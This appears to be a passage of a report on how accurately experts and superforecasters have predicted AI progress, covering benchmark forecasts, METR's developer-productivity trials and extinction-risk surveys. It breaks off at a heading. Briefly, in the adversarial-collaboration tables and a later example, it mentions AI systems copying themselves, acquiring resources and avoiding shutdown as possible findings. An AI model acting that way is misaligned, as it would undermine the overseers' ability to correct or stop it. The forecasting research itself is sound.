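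Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, began a contest in 2021 in which forecasters predicted benchmark scores for the following years. Their central forecast for the MATH benchmark in mid-2022 was about 13%, but the best system scored about 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on such benchmarks, with results in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". In Steinhardt's contest, image-recognition systems improved a little more slowly than expected at resisting pictures designed to fool them.

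Steinhardt's contest and the XPT, sometimes cited as two cases of forecasters underestimating AI, are largely evidence of the same error, because they overlap in time and both include the MATH benchmark.

ESPAI's milestone forecasts are harder to grade because respondents give dates for broadly defined tasks. In the 2016 round, the median dates included 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing a high-school essay and 2027 for driving a truck. Chatbots were writing passable school essays by 2023, about three years before the median date. A median of 2026 leaves half the probability for earlier years, so the early arrival doesn't necessarily make the forecast wrong. The grade for translation depends on whether a machine has to match an ordinary bilingual person or a professional, and in which languages.

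LEAP's questions are narrower. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, its panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the answer for 2026 can't be lower than that.

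A reader's comment under the institute's post makes the miss look smaller. The test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost seven percentage points. At the time of the survey, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median expert had in effect forecast two for 2026, so the forecast was off by three programming problems. The site also changes its problems over time, and later models may find the new ones harder. Even so, within weeks a model reached the score that the median expert had expected to take five years.

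LEAP has also asked about METR's time horizon, a measure of task length, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. METR fits a curve to show how a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through the chosen rate. The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%.

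The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. That was already above the public's median and only about 20 minutes below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

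It is too early to count this as another miss. Measured horizons rise in jumps, when METR tests a new model, and a large jump in May doesn't mean there will be another before December. To get from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year, the horizon would have to double about every seven months, which is also the long-run trend for METR's 50% measure. A sensible person might therefore reach the experts' forecast by extending that trend. The forecast will be clearly too low only if a later model far exceeds it.

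The same survey asked when a system would reach a time horizon of eight hours at 80% success. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months from 3 hours 6 minutes, it would reach eight hours in about ten months, in early 2027. So either all three groups expected a marked slowdown, or they hadn't seen the new result when they answered. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did, the reverse of the pattern in the XPT.

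### A panel that expected fast progress

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey with quite different respondents, asking for forecasts about AI in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people took part, most of them recruited through social media and the site's newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually no more than five years. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%. A group with these views would be expected to overestimate AI more than most.

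On benchmarks, their medians were mostly close:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Best score after o3 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | no change given | 62% | 82% |
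| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | no change given | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The timing of the survey happened to help some respondents. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and OpenAI announced its o3 model during that period. Those who answered in January knew that the best FrontierMath score had risen from 2% to 24%, and had to forecast only the remaining rise to 40.7%. The RE-Bench result covers only one model on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher.

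The largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents had left and found two likely causes. Some respondents had judged the test to be hard without looking at the trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would attract scrutiny. Any forecast of a published score involves predicting both what the technology can do and what companies will choose to publish.

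Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the danger ratings it gives its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would go from low to medium, 65% that the rating for models acting on their own would do the same, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would go from medium to high. All three happened. The Brier penalties are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, an average of 0.26, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. The median forecasts favored the correct outcome on the first two questions, but not confidently enough to offset the error on weapons. Epoch AI thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much AI could help people with little training, an error that biologists and superforecasters also made in a separate study. A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer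 because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025.

Respondents' forecasts were least accurate for revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the questionnaire, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024 the total was closer to $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the later figure would have given $19.2 billion. The remaining error of about $11 billion came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold.

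But they overestimated how much public concern about technology would grow. When pollsters asked Americans to name the country's most important problem, fewer than 0.5% had been naming computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, found a similar pattern when she scored her own answers. She was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and far too pessimistic about revenue. She notes that people usually say the opposite, that AI does well on tests and disappoints in practice.

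*2025 in AI predictions* checked public predictions about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI's progress. Its author points out a selection effect, since people who expect little to happen in the next year rarely publish that prediction. Surveys partly avoid this by asking everyone the same question, although people who answer a newsletter's survey about AI have also selected themselves. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announces a new round, which adds a question on how much AI speeds up work.

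### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

The best-known forecast that was too optimistic about AI concerns its effect on programmers' productivity. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, of about two hours each, on large public software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the organisers chose at random, with equal odds, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

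Before the results were known, 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts read a detailed description of the trial and predicted the outcome. On average, the economists expected AI to cut working time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts by 38%. The programmers in the trial expected a cut of 24%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

None of the 54 machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown, and the least optimistic expected no effect. At least one economist expected tasks to take 82% longer, which was too pessimistic, but three-quarters of the economists expected them to take at least 26% less time.

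The experts had money at stake, though not much. Becker and colleagues asked for the ratio of working time without AI to working time with it, and paid

max(0, $50 × (1 − (true ratio − guessed ratio)²))

with a maximum of $100 instead of $50 for about a third of the experts. A slowdown of 19% means a true ratio of about 0.84. An expert who predicted a 38% saving would have guessed about 1.61 and still earned about $20. Anyone who predicted a saving of more than about 46% earned nothing, and at least a quarter of each group did so. The floor at zero makes the rule improper, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge, because a forecaster who is already far enough out loses nothing by being even further out. It seems unlikely that this explains much of the error, since the programmers made the same mistake without the rule.

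Past research is a more likely cause of the error. Earlier experiments had found that AI sped up programming tasks by 21% and 56%, and a forecaster who used these as a base rate would have landed near the experts' average. But those experiments were the wrong comparison because they used artificial tasks, in one case writing a very simple web server. METR's programmers were working on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code, and they had knowledge of those projects that the AI lacked.

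The programmers' forecasts are an unusually clear case of good discrimination with poor calibration. The overall level of the forecasts was wrong, but the programmers could tell which tasks would take longer. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for those without. The programmers also had some idea of where AI would help. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks for which they predicted the largest savings, and the slowdown grew as the predicted savings shrank.

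After months of work, the programmers still estimated that AI had cut their task times by 20%, when it had increased them by 19%. This is awkward for any organiser who plans to settle a forecast by asking the people involved what happened, as LEAP will do with its vote on the pace of AI progress in 2030.

The slowdown is also only one result. All 88 experts were forecasting the same quantity, so their errors are no more independent than those on the four AI questions in the XPT. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings, such as new projects or unfamiliar code, or to later AI systems.

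### What METR has measured since

In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools, but programmers' strong preference for using AI caused problems. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, say the new data are unreliable. Among ten programmers from the first trial, AI now appeared to reduce working time by 18% (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among 47 new recruits, the apparent reduction was 4% (15% less to 9% more).

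Both figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which are likely to be the ones where AI saves the most time. One participant finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken.

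METR therefore thinks AI was probably helping these programmers by early 2026, but it cannot say by how much. The 88 experts were wrong about the first half of 2025, but they may have been early by about a year, which is a less serious mistake than the headline result suggests. The trial is not enough for an organiser to conclude that experts always exaggerate AI's usefulness.

Since then METR has tried cheaper methods. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a METR researcher had a language model read 5,305 records of seven colleagues working with Claude Code and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13, depending on the person. The researcher treats these estimates as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is much lower.

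METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median answer to how much more valuable their work had become was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks that would once have taken too long to be worth doing, such as making an elaborate chart of little value. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

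On one of the survey's value questions, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR could check that prediction by asking the same people again in 2027, but this would only show whether they can predict their own later answers, not whether those answers are true.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead compares two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot on one task and didn't measure how either group would have done without AI, so it can't settle whether the experts' 38% would be right today.

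In November 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), based on the company's index of benchmark results. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

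Some well-informed people had expected less acceleration. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team hadn't expected much either. This check is rougher than the others because Mowshowitz paraphrases the forecast, which may have been about a slightly different quantity, and compares it with a figure that is itself an estimate. Outsiders also can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most useful, because Anthropic removed it from the public version.

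In informal polls, by contrast, Anthropic's employees said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because the employees put little effort into their answers and because a speedup for one person doesn't mean an equal speedup for the company. Using their answers to settle a forecast would have made Greenblatt's error look very large.

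### Which errors recur

The only error that recurs regularly is underestimating how fast benchmark scores will rise. Panels drawn from a broad range of experts and forecasters made it in Steinhardt's contest, in the XPT and in LEAP's programming question. The rapid improvement of language models after 2021 explains most of the error in the first two, so they count as roughly one surprise. The LEAP result is a second, more recent one, but it rests on 15 problems. An organiser therefore has reason to suspect that a cautious benchmark forecast is too low, but not enough evidence to say how much to raise it.

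The AI Digest survey is the main reason to doubt that forecasters generally underestimate benchmark progress. Its respondents expected rapid progress and were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Underestimation may therefore be a feature of certain panels, and perhaps certain years, more than of benchmark forecasting in general. Raising all the AI Digest medians to correct for the XPT's underestimates would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened the one for SWE-bench Verified.

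Forecasts of AI's real-world effects have missed in both directions, which doesn't fit the popular view that forecasters expect too much too soon. Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help experienced programmers in early 2025 and how much the public would worry about AI. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, the rise in OpenAI's rating for weapons risks and, if METR's estimate is right, the acceleration of research at Anthropic. These questions have little in common, and nobody has checked enough of them to find a pattern.

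AI's effect on a programmer's working day is harder to forecast than benchmark scores, partly because benchmarks have a published series of past scores that even a careless forecaster can extend. In 2025 the only evidence on programmers' working days was a few experiments on artificial tasks. METR has tried to build a comparable series, but it keeps encountering programmers who won't work without AI. Estimates of harm depend mostly on real-world effects like this one, and an organiser can't tell from the forecasts checked so far whether to adjust such estimates up or down.

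## Whether near-term accuracy shows whom to trust on distant risks

The XPT's specialists forecast all four of the AI results described above more accurately than its superforecasters did, and they also gave a much higher probability of extinction from AI. Many readers conclude that the specialists' estimate for 2100 deserves more trust, because people who understood AI better in 2022 probably understand its dangers better too. Others argue for using the superforecasters' estimate because superforecasters have the better record on world events. Both arguments rest on the assumption that accuracy over two or three years carries over to a forecast for the end of the century.

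Hardly anyone has tested long-range forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, cites research by Tetlock and others in which experts beat simple base rates on some questions even 25 years ahead. But the experts were much less accurate 25 years ahead than over the first two years. The questions were also about slow-moving features of world politics, which AI does not much resemble.

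### The tournament's own test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. For every risk, the correlation was close to zero and not statistically significant. The accurate forecasters' estimates didn't cluster at the high or the low end, as they might have if those forecasters knew something about distant risks that others didn't.

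This rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate one. If all 169 participants had a score, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.15 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Luck also affects scores on 38 questions, which pulls any correlation towards zero. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from lasting differences in skill, the observed correlation would be half the true one (the square root of a quarter). A true correlation of 0.3 would then show up as 0.15, and the institute would have had only about an even chance of detecting it.

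The scores cover questions about AI, hydrogen prices, nuclear weapons and other subjects. People worried about AI might have done better than others on the AI questions and worse on the rest, and the two effects would cancel out. The institute could score the AI questions separately, but they are so closely linked that the result would depend mostly on one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models.

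Even a clear correlation would not show that anyone's risk estimate was right. If the best forecasters all said 0.4%, they might share a habit of expecting little change, which scores well in most years but would fail badly in a year of drastic change. Good forecasters also don't all give low estimates. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the forecasting team Samotsvety and the website Metaculus, both strong performers in a recent contest, put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster does, but conceded that this is a tiny sample.

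The near-term questions may also have been poorly suited to distinguishing specialists from superforecasters. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the two groups often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. For example, the specialists expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. It happened in 2025, earlier than either group expected, and the five-year difference between their forecasts does little to explain the eightfold difference in their estimates of extinction risk.

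### How little the argument moved anyone

The XPT's 3% for human extinction from AI is the AI specialists' median, as Rosenberg and colleagues report, though people sometimes take it for the view of all its experts. The superforecasters' median on the same question was 0.38%. The experts' 6% and the superforecasters' 1%, which are also cited, are for human extinction from any cause.

Participants also estimated the risk of a catastrophe, which 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* defines as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years. The specialists put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.13%. The specialists' figure is nearly six times as high, so the two groups disagree about more than whether AI could kill the last few thousand survivors.

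Four months of paid argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Karger and colleagues say this would be puzzling if participants were carefully weighing clues about the future, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. Participants won't be embarrassed by a wrong forecast for 2100, because the outcome won't be known for decades. In support, Karger and colleagues report that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near term, where the results would soon be known.

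A more charitable explanation is that someone who thinks the danger will come from systems much more capable than today's has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years. Her forecasts would show the same pattern even if she were weighing the evidence well.

The institute also found that participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. This could happen even if the low estimates are no more accurate. If most participants give low answers and everyone assumes that others think somewhat as they do, the worried minority will predict the group badly, whether or not its worry is justified. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI did overestimate how worried others were.

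### Looking for the questions that would change people's minds

Some critics of the XPT thought the two groups hadn't had enough time to consider each other's arguments. In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and agree on what evidence would settle the dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it, mostly AI safety researchers. The sceptics had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended or approved people for the worried group.

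Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The two groups argued on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. By the end, each side could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. But they still disagreed on the main question, the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy.

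| Question | Median of the worried group | Median of the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first answer | 25% | 0.10% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final answer | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
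| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six said this was because governments had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. At the end, the two groups' estimates still did not overlap, since the most worried sceptic said 2% and the least worried member of the other group said 2.4%. The persistence of the gap after so much discussion is more informative than its size, which is not evidence about the field as a whole because the organisers chose people who disagreed.

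It is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration to leave opponents unpersuaded. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars were asked whether such a project had changed their own or their adversary's beliefs, about 34% described a change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars could run an experiment together and learn when each theory held, but nobody can test predictions about the year 2100 that way.

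As a substitute, Rosenberg and colleagues asked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates of the catastrophe. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. For each, they gave the chance that the event would happen and their estimate of catastrophe if it did. The organisers then calculated the estimate if it did not. These are the group medians for five of the events:

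| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Catastrophe estimate if it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off | Worried | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | Worried | 20% | 6% | 32.4% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
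| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Worried | 30% | 28% | 16.7% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend | Worried | 5% | 2% | 23.8% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Worried | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% |
| | Sceptics | 2% | 0.20% | 0.12% |

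The question about evaluators was expected to do the most to narrow the disagreement between the two groups. The organisers paired each worried participant with each sceptic, and in the median pair, learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Six questions had no value to the median person in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year or more.

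Each group's most informative question was whether people who already agreed with it would change their minds. That may be sensible, since people you trust would presumably have a good reason to do so. But it also means neither group had found an event it considered more informative than a change of opinion on its own side.

Low estimates are hard to move for a mathematical reason. A person's present estimate must equal the average of her possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

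P(catastrophe) = P(event) × P(catastrophe if event) + P(no event) × P(catastrophe if no event)

A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can therefore give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. She has to expect that her estimate will probably change little. The same rule limits the worried group less, because an estimate of 25% can move a long way in either direction.

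The groups came much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years. The organisers listed outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that at least one would happen, and the worried group gave 40%. The organisers had both lengthened the period and broadened the outcomes, so either change could explain the agreement. Broadening the outcomes alone probably wouldn't have been enough, since the groups were still far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of people before 2100, with the worried group at 32% and the sceptics at 1%.

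Both groups also expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They disagreed about whether such systems would want to harm people, whether killing everyone would still be hard, and how well society would respond. Benchmark scores provide little evidence on these questions. They are relevant to how soon powerful systems will arrive, which matters to sceptics who think the dangers will come after 2100. In the XPT, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when told to assume AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2070. But quadrupling their original 0.38% gives only about 1.5%, half the specialists' original figure.

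### How many outcomes it would take

Suppose two forecasters answered many independent questions of the same kind as extinction from AI, and one gave each event a 3% chance while the other gave it 0.38%. Each event that happens shifts the odds towards the first forecaster by a factor of 0.03/0.0038, or about 7.9. Each event that doesn't happen shifts them towards the second by a factor of 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.027.

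Taking logarithms lets these shifts be added up. If 3% is right, the average evidence from one question is

0.03 ln(0.03/0.0038) + 0.97 ln(0.97/0.9962) ≈ 0.0620 − 0.0259 ≈ 0.036

This is also the average amount by which the first forecaster's logarithmic score would be better. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the total has to be ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 83 questions. If 0.38% is right, the average is

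0.0038 ln(0.0038/0.03) + 0.9962 ln(0.9962/0.97) ≈ −0.0079 + 0.0266 ≈ 0.019

and it takes about 160.

Even this many questions might not give an answer. If 3% is right, 83 questions produce odds of 20 to 1 only if at least three of the events happen, which has about a 46% chance. If 0.38% is right, 160 questions produce those odds only if none of the events happens, which has about a 54% chance. An organiser who wanted to be fairly sure of a verdict would need considerably more questions.

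Extinction from AI is a single forecasting question. If humanity survives to 2100, a reader who started with even odds between the two forecasts should give the lower one about 50.7%. Treating each year as a separate test doesn't help, because the yearly probabilities are much smaller and all the years together provide exactly the same evidence as survival to 2100.

Forecasts of other possible extinctions can't provide enough cases either. Asteroids, engineered diseases and nuclear war each have their own causes, so someone who judges asteroid risk well may know nothing about AI. Most of these events also have a single outcome for the whole species.

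### Smaller events as stand-ins

Organisers can get more evidence from questions about less rare events on which the two sides disagree more. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters to produce 75 such questions, and arranged them in simplified networks of linked probabilities. On the question about evaluators, the worried group gave a 25% chance that they would find these abilities by 2030, and the sceptics gave 1%. If evaluators do find them, the odds shift by 25 to 1 towards the worried group's forecast. If the 25% is right, one such question provides on average about 0.60 units of evidence, more than 16 times as much as a question about extinction, and about five independent ones would be enough for odds of 20 to 1 in the worried group's favour. If the 1% is right, it would take about twelve to reach the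 same odds in the sceptics' favour.

But those odds concern the evaluators' findings, not the catastrophe. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic would raise her estimate of the probability of catastrophe to only 1%, while the median worried participant would still be at 25%. To choose between these estimates, a reader has to decide how much more likely someone who is right about the smaller event is to be right about the larger one. Suppose she thinks that whichever group forecasts the smaller events better has a 60% chance of being closer on extinction. However many smaller events she observes, she can never be more than 60% confident that either group is closer on extinction.

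Near-term accuracy is a better guide to distant risks in fields where people understand how small failures lead to large ones. A nuclear engineer who has counted valve failures knows from the plant's design what else must fail before the core melts. For AI, people disagree about how small failures would lead to large ones. One question in the adversarial collaboration was about two events in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people by 2030. In ten-minute forecasts, the median worried participant put the later catastrophe at 37% if this happened and about 23% if it didn't. In a longer exercise on much the same question, the figures were 17% and 23%, so the deaths now lowered the forecast instead of raising it. With so few participants, that reversal may be chance. People who thought for longer may also have given more weight to how governments would react, as they might after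 any disaster that frightened them.

Two people may also picture different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of an AI system resisting shutdown. A worried participant may imagine it holding out against a government, while a sceptic may imagine a harmless case that only technically counts. Both could later agree that the event had happened without either learning from it what the other had expected them to.

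### What the answers in 2030 could add

The next XPT questions resolve in 2030. They include spending on computing research, labour force participation in rich countries, and the share of the American economy from software and information services. These are closer than benchmarks to the large changes that many forecasts of AI risk assume. The most direct question is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, to which the specialists gave 9% and the superforecasters 1%. A yes would favour the specialists by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

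The institute will also be able to check whether people who were accurate up to 2025 are still accurate on forecasts five to eight years ahead, and whether the best forecasters over that period hold different views about extinction. If accuracy doesn't last even until 2030, there will be little reason to expect it to last until 2100. If it does, the case for trusting good forecasters will be stronger, but it will still require extrapolating over a much longer period. Most of the XPT's forecasts of extinction or catastrophe by 2030 were so low that researchers will learn little if those events don't happen.

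Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions resolve at the same time, and on some of them one group will prove much more accurate than the other. The groups' forecasts differed most on whether the American government would require AI systems to be tested before release. The worried group gave this an 80% chance and the sceptics 10%. Yet the median person in each group said the answer would not change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe at all.

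## How much wording and averaging change the answer

We can check whether forecasts for 2100 are consistent with one another long before we can compare them with events. If researchers give very different answers to two questions that mean nearly the same thing, at least one of the answers must be badly wrong. ESPAI suits this check because AI Impacts assigns its question versions at random, so a large difference between two versions comes from the questions rather than from who answered them.

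### Tasks and occupations

ESPAI asks two questions about when machines will be able to replace human workers entirely. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, without help. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, ESPAI tells respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not employers adopt it, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

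An occupation is made up of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it's hard to see what occupation could be left, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet researchers expect it decades later. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 round, they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2098, a gap of 56 years. In 2023 the dates were 2047 and 2116. Announcing the 2023 results, AI Impacts remarked that the two questions had received very different answers "as always".

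The researchers who ran the survey say it is unclear why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and questions may be part of the reason. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and noted two such differences. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines will be able to do several specific jobs.

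The assumption that science avoids major disruption can't explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities had a median of 50% for HLMI within 40 years, but only 10% for FAOL within 50. For fear of disruption to explain the whole difference, they would have to give science at most a 20% chance of avoiding a major disruption over that period, since 20% of 50% is 10%, and hardly anyone is that pessimistic.

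The earlier questions about jobs may matter more. Someone who has just been thinking about surgeons can easily imagine an occupation that resists automation for a long time, while "every task" may bring to mind short, well-defined pieces of work. One of LEAP's authors, replying to Bouchard (2025), *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, says people can reasonably dispute that automating all tasks amounts to automating all occupations. That disagreement might justify a gap of a few years, but it seems unlikely to explain one of 56 years.

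Readers rarely see both dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two results. Six gave only HLMI and one gave both. Even careful readers can misstate the definitions. Sarma and colleagues mention the 69-year gap in their review, but they describe HLMI as machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. That is much easier to achieve than the survey's definition, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so the researchers who answered 2047 look more sceptical about AI than they were.

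### Asking for a date or for a probability

ESPAI also varies the kind of answer it asks for. Half the respondents receive fixed probabilities and say how many years it will take until a milestone is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half receive fixed years and give the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. Each person keeps the same format throughout the survey. These are the raw medians from 2023:

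| Milestone | Asked for a number of years | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
| FAOL | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

People asked to name a date expected HLMI much sooner than people asked how likely it was by a given year. The first group's median date for a 50% chance was 2043, 20 years away. The second group's median probability was only 30% for 2043 and didn't reach 50% until 2063. The published date of 2047 lies between the two because AI Impacts combined the answers from both formats.

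The pattern for FAOL is similar. A straight line between the first group's answers of 10% at 40 years and 50% at 70 years gives about 23% at 50 years, while the second group's answer for 50 years was 10%.

Narrower milestones show the same effect, as in Adamczewski's example of retail sales. When respondents gave the probability that machines could do a salesperson's job by 2043, the median was 50%. When they gave the year in which that probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

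One possible explanation is that asking for a date implies that the technology will arrive, so people think less about what might delay it. The effect of asking for a date adds to the effect of asking about tasks rather than occupations. A journalist could truthfully report from the 2023 survey either that researchers see a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2043, or that they see only a 10% chance of machines being able to do every job by 2073.

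### Percentages and odds

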